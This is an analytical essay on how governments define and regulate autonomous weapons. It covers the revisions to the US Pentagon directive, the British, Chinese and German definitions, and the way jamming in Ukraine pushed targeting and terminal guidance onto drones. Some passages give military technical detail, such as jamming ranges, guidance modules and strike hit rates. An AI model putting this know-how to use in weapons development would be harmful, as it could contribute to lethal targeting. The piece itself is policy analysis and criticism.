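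Any other autonomous weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They review it before formal development, the stage after research and early design, and again before it enters service. In the first review, they check that the design leaves room for human judgement, that the weapon can finish an attack in the intended time or else stop, and that the design guards against failure and hijacking. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. In the second, they look at test results, training, the operator's controls and a completed legal review. If there is an urgent military need, they can ask the deputy secretary to waive these requirements, except for the legal review.

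### How a review came to be taken for a ban

Neither version of the directive prohibits any type of autonomous weapon or uses the phrase "human in the loop." Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who directed the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the drafters left the phrase out on purpose. Under the 2012 text, even a weapon that selects people as targets could go ahead if the three reviewers approved it, because the rule against such targeting limits only the exemption for defensive weapons.

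Many readers nevertheless took the senior review for a moratorium. Gubrud (2015) cites a headline in *Wired* that presented the directive as a promise that "[a] human will always decide when a robot kills you." The mistake was understandable, because an offensive autonomous weapon was forbidden unless three senior officials approved it, and nobody outside the Pentagon had heard of them approving one. Mark Gubrud, an arms control writer, instead read the directive as an instruction to develop autonomous weapons, which overrode long-standing resistance within the military.

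According to Horowitz, many people inside the Pentagon also believed that the directive prohibited autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups seemed to imagine that the Pentagon was stockpiling them. Senior leaders sometimes spoke of a human-in-the-loop requirement that did not exist. One senior Air Force official described a commitment to "meaningful human control", a phrase used by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The US government has consistently opposed that phrase because many guided weapons already in service would not meet the standard. American policy does promise a human in the loop for decisions on using nuclear weapons, which may have added to the confusion. The directive's classes of weapons are also easy to mix up. Human Rights Watch, in a careful analysis of the 2023 text, says the exemption for defensive weapons covers semi-autonomous systems, when it covers supervised autonomous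 ones.

Horowitz's examples show how little the standard may require at the moment of attack. One is a future air-to-air missile that finds its target with image-recognition software and cannot be called back. Horowitz considers this enough human judgement because a commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has launched the missile. In another example, an uncrewed aircraft ordered to attack enemy bombers identifies them and fires by itself. The commander who ordered the mission supplies the judgement and bears the responsibility. Horowitz expects closer oversight for an autonomous tank, since the ground is cluttered and today's software would struggle there.

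The Congressional Research Service similarly reads the standard as requiring human involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" forces use a weapon. On this reading, a person can satisfy the standard before any target is in sight. That makes the standard about as hard to breach as the old requirement for "positive human control" over air defences. The directive's testing rules and senior review therefore restrict weapons more than its central phrase does.

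Senior officials' loose statements make it harder to establish the accepted meaning of the rule. But the Pentagon's formal position has been consistent, from the 2018 statement that "appropriate" is flexible to the briefings on the 2023 text.

### The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile

In the autumn of 2013, a B-1 bomber launched an experimental Lockheed Martin weapon, the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, off southern California. According to a New York Times report, *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (Markoff, 2014), the pilots directed the missile at first, but halfway to its destination it cut contact with them. It then picked one of three ships, an uncrewed 260-foot freighter, and hit it.

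That December, Gubrud asked officials at a Pentagon robotics contest whether the missile was an autonomous weapon. They did not answer, but John Markoff, the Times reporter, later confirmed that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous. The missile therefore did not need senior review.

Gubrud argued that the label obscured what the missile does. In a company video it steers around unexpected threats, searches for a fleet, identifies one ship among several and plans its final approach, all without contact with a person. The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, but in 2012 it defined selection only as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged. Gubrud asked what an operator has to specify. It could be a named ship, a place, a type of vessel or a kind of behaviour, and it could be specified before the weapon starts searching. If nominating a target is enough, Gubrud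 wrote, even the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous. Gubrud also raised the possibility of reinterpretation, asking whether the answers would "grow more permissive as the technology advances".

Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, replied a week after the Times story. *Are "precision-guided munitions" really "killer robots"?* (Horowitz and Scharre 2014) introduced an article they had written to distinguish smart weapons from killer robots. In exchanges that Gubrud quotes, they said that the human's decision is what matters. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only what "a human has decided" to engage, and they preferred not to call anything the missile does a decision. They also pointed to the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War that homed in on propeller noise, and said that if weapons like that were autonomous, the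 whole debate would be "a lot of fuss for nothing". Lipton (2023), citing Scharre's term "limited autonomy", notes in the New York Times that the Harpoon, an older American anti-ship missile, also homes in on its target after launch and generally cannot be recalled.

Scharre and Horowitz are right about the history. The 2012 directive expressly covers missiles that lock on after launch, and it lets an operator select a group of targets instead of a single one. The missile was flying within a year of the directive, so engineers must already have been working on it while officials were drafting the text. The Pentagon's classification of the missile is not an example of drift, because it did not stretch an old definition to fit a new weapon.

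Gubrud makes the stronger argument about what the label leaves out. If operators select a group of three ships, the missile chooses which one to sink, but the senior officials who review autonomous target selection don't have to review this case. Gubrud proposed calling any weapon autonomous if it completes an attack without further human action, and then openly listing the kinds that governments would tolerate. Many homing missiles would then count as autonomous, and officials would have to defend each exemption instead of relying on a definition.

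The operator has less control over which ship the missile hits when the target is farther away or the sighting is older. Suppose the missile flies at 300 m/s and the target is 300 km away. The flight takes about 17 minutes. In that time a warship doing 30 knots can move 15.4 km in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of nearly 750 square km. If the sighting was already half an hour old at launch, the circle grows to about 5,900 square km, and other ships may be in it. A seeker that can tell ships apart makes the missile less likely to hit the wrong one, but it also makes commanders more willing to fire into a large area on old information.

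The 2023 text restricts this by defining a "specific target group" for the first time, as a discrete group such as "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" rather than a general class or a particular model of target. An order to attack one group of warships that a patrol aircraft is following fits the definition, but an order to attack any destroyer of a certain type in a stretch of sea does not. The same glossary makes another term less clear. It now defines target selection as the "identification" of a target for engagement, but it also lists identifying potential targets among the tasks that a semi-autonomous weapon may do by itself. The two entries are consistent only if the operator has already identified the target or its group, and when the operator has identified only the group, the missile still chooses the ship.

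### What changed in 2023

Pentagon rules require officials to reissue, update or cancel a directive within ten years. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that this deadline prompted the release. He later added other reasons, including widespread misreadings of the directive and the war in Ukraine, where jamming had cut the links between drones and their operators.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
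| Human judgement | "Appropriate levels" | The same phrase | None |
| Where people exercise it | Not specified | Reviewers consider the planned "planning and employment processes" | Clarified |
| Autonomous weapon | Needs no further action by "a human operator" | "An operator", defined as a person | None |
| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group, not a class or model | Tightened |
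| Defensive exemption | Weapons aboard crewed platforms or at staffed bases | Adds networked weapons elsewhere, and defence of uncrewed vehicles | Loosened |
| Drones that lose contact | Must not select new targets, unless senior officials approve | No separate rule, but an autonomous mode triggers review unless exempt | Mostly rearranged |
| Bounds on an attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions | Tightened |
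| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as expected | To "provide sufficient confidence" | Loosened |
| Modified weapons | No detailed test for renewed approval | New approval after substantial changes to software, mission, setting or targets | Tightened |
| Exempt weapons | No required record of the reason | Officials record it before development and before fielding | Tightened |
| Waiver | Legal review excepted | No such exception | Loosened |
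| AI ethics | Not mentioned | Five principles from 2020 | Mostly clarified |
| Working group | None | Advises on and prepares reviews | Clarified |

The largest loosening is the wider exemption for defensive weapons. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a commentary on the new text, Scharre (2023) explains that the old rule kept people near the weapon so they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Under the new rule, a missile battery can defend a base from another location while its operator supervises it remotely over a network. Breaking Defense, a news site, concluded that such a weapon may still fire if the network fails and nobody on site can stop it. The text is unclear on this point because it defines an operator-supervised weapon as one "designed" to let operators intervene in time, and a weapon could still meet that definition while its link is down.

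The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is broader, because it doesn't require the attack to be too fast or too large for people to handle. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, told Breaking Defense that a lot depends on the word "defending". In enemy territory, almost any weapon on a drone could count as defending it. Kallenborn gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon. If it wandered near an enemy tank formation, it could fight without anyone having sought senior approval, because the exemption covers attacks on equipment, and tanks count as equipment even though they usually have people inside.

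Under the new waiver, the armed services must still have lawyers review a weapon, but in an emergency senior officials could skip checking that the lawyers had approved it. The new text lets any one of four officials ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review, and it drops the words that protected the legal review. Another paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires that legal review.

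Scharre reads the new limit on area to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". That is correct, but the bounds only have to match what the commander and operator intend, and a commander may intend a very large area. The rule on modified weapons is stricter. An approved weapon must now go through both reviews again if a software update substantially changes how it works or if it is moved to a very different battlefield. Human Rights Watch notes that this could address an old complaint about early armed drones, which escaped proper review because they had entered service as unarmed surveillance aircraft.

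Some of the remaining changes affect how officials work more than what they may approve. Scharre writes that the 2012 directive had no "box to check" when a weapon moved through the purchasing system, so a weapon that needed review could have missed it. The working group includes staff from the policy, purchasing, research, testing, legal and AI offices and the Joint Staff. It advises programme managers on whether they need a review and, Horowitz told Breaking Defense, puts "the paper package together" for the officials who decide.

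The Pentagon's ethical principles already required its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The directive turns part of this into a design rule that relevant staff must be able to understand, audit and explain a weapon's technology and data sources. Scharre connects the rule to deep learning, which took off in 2012 and often produces software that people struggle to explain. How much the rule restricts weapons depends on how good an explanation reviewers accept.

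Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure would give programme managers a "green light", because they would know which criteria to meet. Clearer instructions can lead to more approvals even if the standard stays the same. The Pentagon made these changes openly and published the text, so they are not drift.

### What is public about reviews and waivers

In March 2019, a little over six years after the directive was issued, the Pentagon told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been "required" to go through senior review. According to Breaking Defense, this could mean either that no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to need a review, or that any that did need one had received a waiver.

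A weapon can avoid review without a waiver in several ways. Officials may class it as semi-autonomous, as they did the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, or as a supervised defensive system. It may still be in research, which the directive does not subject to senior review. In early 2023 the most advanced American projects, including the Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft and the Navy's uncrewed ships, were at that stage. Staff may also never have proposed the weapon because they wrongly believed the directive forbade it. Horowitz describes such "imaginary" barriers as a real obstacle. A count of zero could therefore reflect restraint, generous definitions, immature technology or a misunderstanding, and the public evidence does not show how much each contributed.

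The Pentagon later stopped giving even that count. At a briefing for campaign groups on 30 January 2023, Human Rights Watch asked whether any weapon had gone through the review. An official said staff were "constantly having conversations" about how weapons fell under the directive but declined to discuss individual systems, although a number would have answered the question. The change might mean that a review had taken place since 2019, or only that officials had become more careful. In June 2026, just after the White House ordered another update, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive.

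Even less is known about waivers, since neither the 2019 statement nor the reported answer in 2023 addressed them. Congress has since required the Pentagon, in a law for the 2025 fiscal year, to report annually to the defence committees until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A law for 2026 requires notice within 30 days of any waiver. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, a summary in a database of AI laws, the notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. Members of those committees may therefore learn things that voters and researchers cannot.

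The records on exempt weapons would be more useful for detecting drift than a count of reviews. Since 2023, officials have had to document each finding that a weapon needs no senior review. If they were gradually reading "specific target group" or "defending" more broadly, those records should show it, but the directive does not require anyone to publish them. Outsiders can compare the 2012 and 2023 texts, but they know of very few decisions in which officials applied them.

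### Human Rights Watch and Horowitz on the rewrite

Horowitz called the 2023 text "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch agreed that it left the policy largely intact, and called it inadequate for that reason. The organisation wants a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and rules for other autonomous weapons. It also objects that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations, and that the directive allows exports, which would end sole US control of the weapons. Horowitz regards the absence of bans as sensible. He sees the senior review as a simple checklist of things any weapon should be able to do, such as working as intended and complying with American law.

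One of the organisation's weaker objections is that the new text deletes several references to "control". One deleted reference was a warning about "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", meaning hijacking, but the new text still requires protection against unauthorised parties who interfere with a weapon. The definition of semi-autonomous weapons also still refers to "operator control". An official told the campaign groups that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgement. But the deletions do fit with US diplomats' repeated objections to the word in international talks.

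Human Rights Watch also fears that the new definition of "unintended engagement" covers only force aimed at the wrong target, and not other harm, such as damage to civilian infrastructure that then hurts people. The official said the change was meant to broaden the definition. Both the old and new definitions include unacceptable collateral damage, so the new one leaves out less than the organisation suggests.

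Its criticism of the testing standard is stronger. "Sufficient confidence" appears six times in the new text and never in the old, and Scharre, who is far friendlier to the policy, also calls it a softer requirement. No test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in battle, so the new phrase may be more accurate. But "sufficient" lets the officials who want the weapon decide how much risk is acceptable, much as "appropriate" lets them decide the human role. Human Rights Watch asks who decides what level of judgement is appropriate. Under the directive, senior reviewers must verify the level for weapons that need their review, while the decision on exempt weapons stays within the ordinary purchasing process.

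The new text also states that minimising failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". This is obvious to a military planner, because a weapon that never fires is useless. Better drafting would not resolve Human Rights Watch's objection, which is that never engaging may be the right answer for some weapons, such as those that would target people.

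Horowitz's own reasons for valuing the senior review weaken this defence. If the review only repeats checks that every weapon undergoes, exempting more weapons from it does no harm. But Horowitz says it also makes senior leaders "take an extra look" at weapons that might cause concern, and can build trust among the troops who will use them. If so, the wider exemptions of 2023 do some harm, because they remove that extra look from networked defences and from armed drones that defend themselves.

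Human Rights Watch wants the reviews to be transparent and waivers to be rare. Horowitz wants the Pentagon to explain more clearly that its policy does not forbid autonomous weapons. Publishing the number and outcomes of reviews would serve both aims. Critics could see whether the reviewers ever refuse a weapon, and programme managers who think the weapons are banned could learn whether anyone has obtained approval.

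## How Britain, Germany and China defined autonomous weapons

In September 2017 *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a UK Ministry of Defence doctrine, stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Royal Navy ships at the time carried Phalanx, a gun that can fire at incoming missiles without an order, but the doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for much more intelligent machines. The Pentagon had instead defined autonomous weapons broadly enough to include Phalanx, then exempted it from senior review. China and Germany have also renounced autonomous weapons, but they defined them so narrowly that the term covers few, if any, weapons an army would want.

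### Britain's test of understanding

The British definition is older than the declaration. *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a Ministry of Defence note about drones, defines an autonomous system as one that is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight. It defines an automated system as one that follows rules people have set in advance, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do.

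The note's commentary described autonomous systems as ones that would "in effect, be self-aware" and would understand a situation as well as a person does. No drone in service or in development came close to this standard. The ministry expected companies to advertise systems with very complex control rules as autonomous, but it would still class them as automated. It gave Phalanx and a land-based version, C-RAM, as examples of fully automated weapons.

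The ministry said that industry and academics used the two words interchangeably, and that it wanted simple definitions because the difference had legal and moral implications. The same chapter suggests using "remotely piloted" instead of "unmanned" when talking to the media, to avoid confusion about how much control people have. The ministry did not give this as a reason for its definition of "autonomous".

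The definition came after Phalanx, which entered service in the 1980s, and easily accommodated it. But the UN talks on autonomous weapons began only in 2014, so officials probably didn't write the definition to escape a treaty. They wrote it for drones, and by 2017 the ministry was applying it to weapons in general to explain what it had renounced.

The 2017 doctrine also promised that British weapons would always be under human control, as "an absolute guarantee" of oversight and accountability. For weapons with automatic modes, the ministry said this meant that a person is always involved in setting the parameters. The ministry could keep both promises and still field a drone that searches a ten-kilometre square for anything shaped like a tank and attacks what it finds. The drone would count as automated because it follows rules, and an officer would have set its parameters by choosing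 the square and the target type.

Other passages were more restrictive. The ministry reasoned that on long missions in complicated settings, whoever was legally responsible would have to supervise the weapon, which implied a two-way data link, though perhaps not a continuous one. It also conceded that a system becomes less predictable as its mission and surroundings become more complex. That weakens the definition of "automated", because an officer can know a drone's rules without knowing what it will come across in a town.

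### Two Lords inquiries and a missing definition

In April 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, Parliament's upper chamber, called the British definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. The committee thought the wording might imply "at least some level of sentience", and the ministry's use of "self-aware" in 2011 supports that reading. The committee's report, *AI in the UK*, recommended that a panel of military and AI experts agree on a new definition within eight months.

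Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor, told the committee that the bar was so high that it was effectively meaningless. Major Kitty McKendrick, a visiting fellow at the think tank Chatham House, defended the underlying distinction, arguing that a weapon set to look for certain features is following a predictable program and is not "genuinely autonomous". The argument is persuasive for a gun that fires at fast objects over open sea, but less so for a drone over a town, for the reason the ministry itself had given.

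Britain was less isolated than the committee suggested. Of the eight other definitions the report lists, two are also very narrow, and neither would cover Phalanx. France required a total absence of human supervision, with no link to the chain of command. Italy required a weapon that makes decisions based on its own learning and is entirely beyond human control.

The committee warned of "an ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry". But the British definition would have let armed forces buy such weapons without breaking the written rule. *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, by the campaign group Article 36, had similarly argued in 2017 that a "narrow and futuristic" definition undermined an otherwise welcome pledge.

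In reply to a parliamentary *Question to the Ministry of Defence*, the government noted that the UN talks had not yet agreed on a definition. In *Shifting definitions* (2018), Article 36 found "welcome flexibility" in a new ministry paper on teams of people and machines. But the ministry later dropped its definition without adopting another. It withdrew the 2017 doctrine, and its notice for *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* refers readers to *UK Air Power*, its general doctrine for air forces.

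*UK Air Power*, last updated in November 2022, repeats that Britain has no armed autonomous aircraft and no intention of developing them. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* (2023), Tom Watts, who had catalogued air defence systems with Bode, asked the government to clarify this claim. Britain had ordered the Switchblade 300, a 2.5 kg American loitering munition with a range of about 10 km. Its maker says the operator must approve each strike and can call it off, but company officials have also said the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". Watts cautioned that outsiders usually cannot verify the operator's role in such systems.

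A second Lords committee took up the question in 2023. Christian Enemark, an academic witness, told the inquiry that the government seemed to feel awkward about the term "autonomous weapons systems" and to prefer "AI-enabled" weapons. That December the committee recommended a definition close to the Pentagon's, under which a weapon is fully autonomous if, once activated, it can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further input from an operator. Phalanx in automatic mode appears to fit this definition, so if ministers had accepted it, they would have had to either explain why Britain already had a fully autonomous weapon or stop saying that it had none.

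They rejected it. The *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) gives three main reasons:

- Campaigners would treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning some weapons, which would threaten British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine.
- The proposed wording looked at what a weapon could do, regardless of the controls on it, and might catch systems that never act autonomously in practice.
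- Adversaries would use international law to restrain responsible states while ignoring it themselves.

The objection about controls is reasonable, since crews can run the same weapon in manual or automatic mode. A definition that classified modes of use instead of machines would largely answer it. The worry about a treaty is less convincing. *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), by the campaign group Drone Wars, ridiculed the idea that adopting a definition would leave Britain more exposed to Russia. The United States has had an official definition since 2012 and has continued to oppose a ban.

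In April 2024, during the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), a minister repeated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. By then Britain no longer used the definition that had given this pledge a meaning, so outsiders could not work out what it ruled out, as they could in 2017, when it ruled out almost nothing.

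Ministers instead promised "context-appropriate human involvement" throughout a system's life. They accepted that a battle at sea or a fast air defence system might warrant more autonomy than fighting in a city. The phrase is about as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Britain has since openly revised its aims in favour of autonomy. The 2017 doctrine held that better weapons required "increasing automation, not autonomy". The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, which the new Labour government accepted, called for much greater use of autonomy and AI in the armed forces. It is harder to judge whether Britain's limits have also changed, because the government has declined to say what it now means by "fully autonomous".

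Dropping the old test may also have had a practical advantage. The 2011 note reported a consensus that artificial intelligence would arrive in more than five but less than 15 years, or by 2026 at the latest. A definition based on understanding a commander's intent excluded every weapon that existed in 2011, but it might not have excluded later ones.

### China's five traits

China had earlier seemed to favour a broad restriction. Its 2016 *Position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* supported a binding agreement on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, modelled on the ban on blinding lasers. (The CCW is the UN convention under which states discuss these weapons.) China argued that such weapons would make wars cheaper and easier to start, and could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians.

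In April 2018 China told the UN talks which weapons it had in mind. They had five traits:

- a payload large enough to kill
- no human intervention or control during the whole task
- no way to stop the weapon once it has started
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills whatever the conditions, setting or target
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities beyond what people expect.

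Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, called this characterisation very narrow, with many exclusions. A few days later the Chinese delegation backed a ban. When campaigners asked what the ban would cover, China said it would cover the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018).

In a 2022 working paper, China kept the list and used it to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as those with "all of the five characteristics". It described acceptable weapons as ones that may be highly autonomous but that people can suspend at any time. A weapon that nobody can recall, but that attacks only one kind of target and never learns, fits neither category.

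The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition developed in the 1980s, comes close to that description. It circles over an area, searches for enemy radars and dives into one. An executive from the defence company Thales told the first Lords inquiry that it would count as an autonomous weapon. Sharkey disagreed, calling it a relatively simple computational system. It can kill, and after launch it needs no one to choose its target. But it attacks radars rather than whatever it meets, and it does not teach itself anything. It therefore lacks at least two of the five traits that China's definition requires, so it falls outside that definition.

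| Definition | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| United States, since 2012 | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | Autonomous |
| Britain, 2011 and 2017 | Automated | Automated |
| Lords committee, 2023 (rejected by ministers) | Fully autonomous | Fully autonomous |
| China, 2018 and 2022 | Not covered, because the crew can stop it and it does not learn | Not covered, because it attacks only radars and does not learn |

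China bought Harpys from Israel in the 1990s, so its definition excludes a weapon it already had. This does not prove that officials wrote it for that purpose. The separate traits were common topics in Geneva that month, where delegations discussed lethality, a "stop button" and self-learning as possible characteristics, according to a summary from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. China's definition is unusual because a weapon must have all the listed traits at once. Few commanders would want a weapon that cannot be stopped, attacks regardless of the target and changes its own behaviour, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a ban on these terms would restrict China very little.

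China's definition was narrow from the start and later papers have not broadened it, so this is not a case of drift. China supports restrictions for humanitarian reasons, but its *Working paper* (2025) supports a balance between humanitarian concerns and "legitimate military security needs". The paper welcomes further UN talks on autonomous weapons but neither repeats the definition's five traits nor withdraws them.

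### Germany's shrinking pledge

In three successive coalition agreements, Germany's governing parties promised to seek an international ban, but the wording became narrower each time. In 2013 they opposed fully automated weapons that take the decision to use force away from people. Read literally, that might have covered Germany's own Patriot systems in automatic mode. In 2018 the governing parties rejected autonomous weapons outside human control, and in 2021 they rejected lethal autonomous weapons *completely* outside human control.

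The European Parliament asked for more than Germany had pledged. *Crunch Time* (2019), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, reports that in September 2018 the Parliament voted by 82% to urge talks on a binding ban. It also wanted a common European position that would guarantee meaningful human control over a weapon's "critical functions", usually understood as selecting and attacking targets. A weapon that selects its own targets could fail that standard and still satisfy the German pledge, because a person who decides when and where to launch it keeps some control.

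Germany changed its view of armed drones more visibly. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, then the junior party in government, blocked a plan to arm the military's drones. A year later they led a coalition whose agreement allowed armed drones. In 2025 the armed forces ordered loitering munitions for trials from two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark, and in February 2026 parliament's budget committee approved larger contracts with both.

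Helsing has said that an operator stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions with its HX-2 drone. An operator who is only on the loop does not have to approve an attack. The coalition pledges would allow either arrangement. They do not require a person to confirm each target, set a minimum time for the decision, or specify what the drone should do if jamming cuts its radio link. Any such requirements have to come from the armed forces' orders and the drone's settings, which officials can change without amending the pledges.

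The parties made their pledges years before the purchases, so they did not write them to fit these drones, and the purchases do not breach them. Germany loosened its position mostly in public, through published agreements and votes in parliament, so this was open revision rather than drift. Drift could still happen if the armed forces first required approval for every strike and later let the drones attack without it, while ministers kept calling both human control.

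## Drones that finish the attack alone in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Ukrainian and Russian drones can now follow a target and hit it after losing contact with their pilots, and a few appear to choose the target themselves. Neither country has published a detailed rule on which of these steps a person must control. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that Ukraine's laws and policies did not define "autonomy" or "autonomous weapons system". Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers for the study.

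Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026) reports that Ukraine's 2024 military doctrine defines unmanned systems as equipment that can carry out tasks autonomously, remotely or by following a pre-set plan. The definition does not specify what a person has to approve. A 2017 defence ministry order sets out how the armed forces should apply the law of war. That law, which also binds Russia, forbids attacks on civilians however a weapon finds its target, but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

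Reports of a stricter Ukrainian rule are unclear. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article from a government-backed outlet, reports that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets "in the final stages of interception". It also says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on autonomous weapons that use AI. Both statements could be true if the ministry has internal instructions, perhaps only for drones that intercept other drones, but no general policy. Without the wording, date and scope of any such instructions, outsiders cannot tell whether practice has departed from them.

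In a submission to the United Nations on military AI, Ukraine listed the emergence of fully autonomous weapons among the main risks to international peace. Russian diplomats have accepted in UN talks that people should control such weapons, but insist that each state may choose how. Russia also voted against the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024.

Practice can therefore only be compared with public assurances. The clearest Ukrainian assurance, as CSIS reported it in 2025, was that people still decided whether to attack and would continue to do so as machines took over other tasks. Russia's statements are too general to compare with what a particular drone does.

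### Jamming and the tasks that moved aboard

The most common Ukrainian-built drones are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by radio while watching live video from the drone's camera. A jammer breaks the link by transmitting a stronger signal on the same frequencies. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within 200–300 m, which is where the pilot most needs precise control. A drone flying at 100 km/h crosses that zone in 7 to 11 seconds. Other jammers cover much larger areas, and Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with its drones.

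Drones also lose contact behind hills and buildings. Even when the link works, the signal can lag by two or three seconds, and a drone flying at 100 km/h travels 56 to 83 m in that time. Another reason to rely less on pilots is that Russia formed a unit called Rubicon to hunt them. In RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, described autonomy as the stage after letting pilots work from distant cities.

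Aboard a warship, an incoming missile leaves people too little time to decide. A drone pilot often has time to choose a target, but then jamming leaves the pilot unable to steer the drone or call off the attack. Jamming therefore makes it only slightly harder to follow a rule that a person must pick the target, but much harder to follow a rule that a person must be able to stop the attack until the end.

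Engineers responded by moving tasks onto the drone, roughly in the order below. The times assume a speed of 100 km/h and a stationary target.

| Task moved aboard | What the drone does | What a person still decides | Time from the last human decision to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellites | Compares its camera view with stored images to stay on course | The target and the route | Hours on a long flight, unless an operator steers the final approach |
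| Target recognition | Marks likely targets on the pilot's screen | Whether to attack a marked object | None, if the pilot steers until impact |
| Lock-on and terminal guidance | Follows the chosen object and steers into it | Which object to attack, and when to lock on | 11 seconds from 300 m, 36 from 1 km, 72 from 2 km |
| Search in an area | Finds an object of a programmed type and attacks it | The area, the types of target and the launch | The whole flight, or 18 minutes for a target 30 km away |

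A drone can navigate by itself for hours while people still choose its target with great care. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study from November 2026 by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, points out that Tomahawk cruise missiles could already navigate by matching images in the 1980s. Ukraine's long-range drones need this method to cross a belt of Russian jamming about 60 km wide along the border, and they often follow a route of more than 1,000 points to avoid air defences. The Lyutyi, reportedly responsible for up to 80% of Ukraine's successful strikes on Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route alone. But in 2025 an operator still steered most of its final approach, after studying a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages.

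Target-recognition software searches video for shapes that resemble those in its training data. According to CSIS, its range grew from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in good conditions. A Ukrainian company, ZIR System, sells the software with a camera and computer about the size of a bar of soap. It can distinguish tanks, artillery and infantry, as well as minivans and civilian cars. The software cannot determine who is inside a minivan, so someone still has to judge whether it is a lawful target.

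Terminal guidance takes over once the pilot has picked an object. With the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian module, the pilot enters a PIN before the mission and flies the drone towards the target area. If jamming starts on the way, a cruise-control mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming. The pilot then finds a target on the video and locks on, and the drone makes its final dive by itself. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the aim, for example towards a thinly armoured part of a tank.

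The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, makes a similar module for $50 to $100. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target. One algorithm tracks the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing its outline.

Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition in wide use since 2022, went through a similar change. Its operator watches video from the weapon and picks a target, though its maker, ZALA, has advertised it as able to find targets autonomously. Footage that Russian channels published from late 2023 shows a message, before some strikes, that the target is locked. This is evidence of terminal guidance, but it does not establish that the Lancet chose any of those targets.

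### What the hit rates measure

The clearest reason to adopt terminal guidance is that more drones hit a target. Kirichenko (2025), in the US Army War College's online journal, gives figures that start from a higher baseline than Bondar's.

| Source and date | Without AI guidance | With AI guidance |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025, overall estimate | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| CSIS, March 2025, operators' estimates for most missions | 10–15% | Not given |
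| CSIS, March 2025, operators' estimates for highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Not given |
| Kirichenko, October 2025 | 30–50% | About 80% |

The improvement seems to depend heavily on the pilot, with novices gaining the most. Raising the success rate from 10% to 70% is a sevenfold gain, while raising it from 50% to 80% is a gain of only 60%. CSIS also describes guided strikes as three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits its own ranges only if the success rate without guidance is close to 20%. Operators can learn to use guidance in half an hour to a day.

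If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, a unit needs an average of 1/*p* drones per hit, or 6.7 at 15% and 1.3 at 75%. To be 90% sure of at least one hit, it needs 15 drones at the lower rate and two at the higher. This roughly agrees with the study's finding that one or two guided drones can achieve what otherwise takes eight or nine. An army short of soldiers would lose a great deal by giving up that advantage to follow a rule about continuous supervision.

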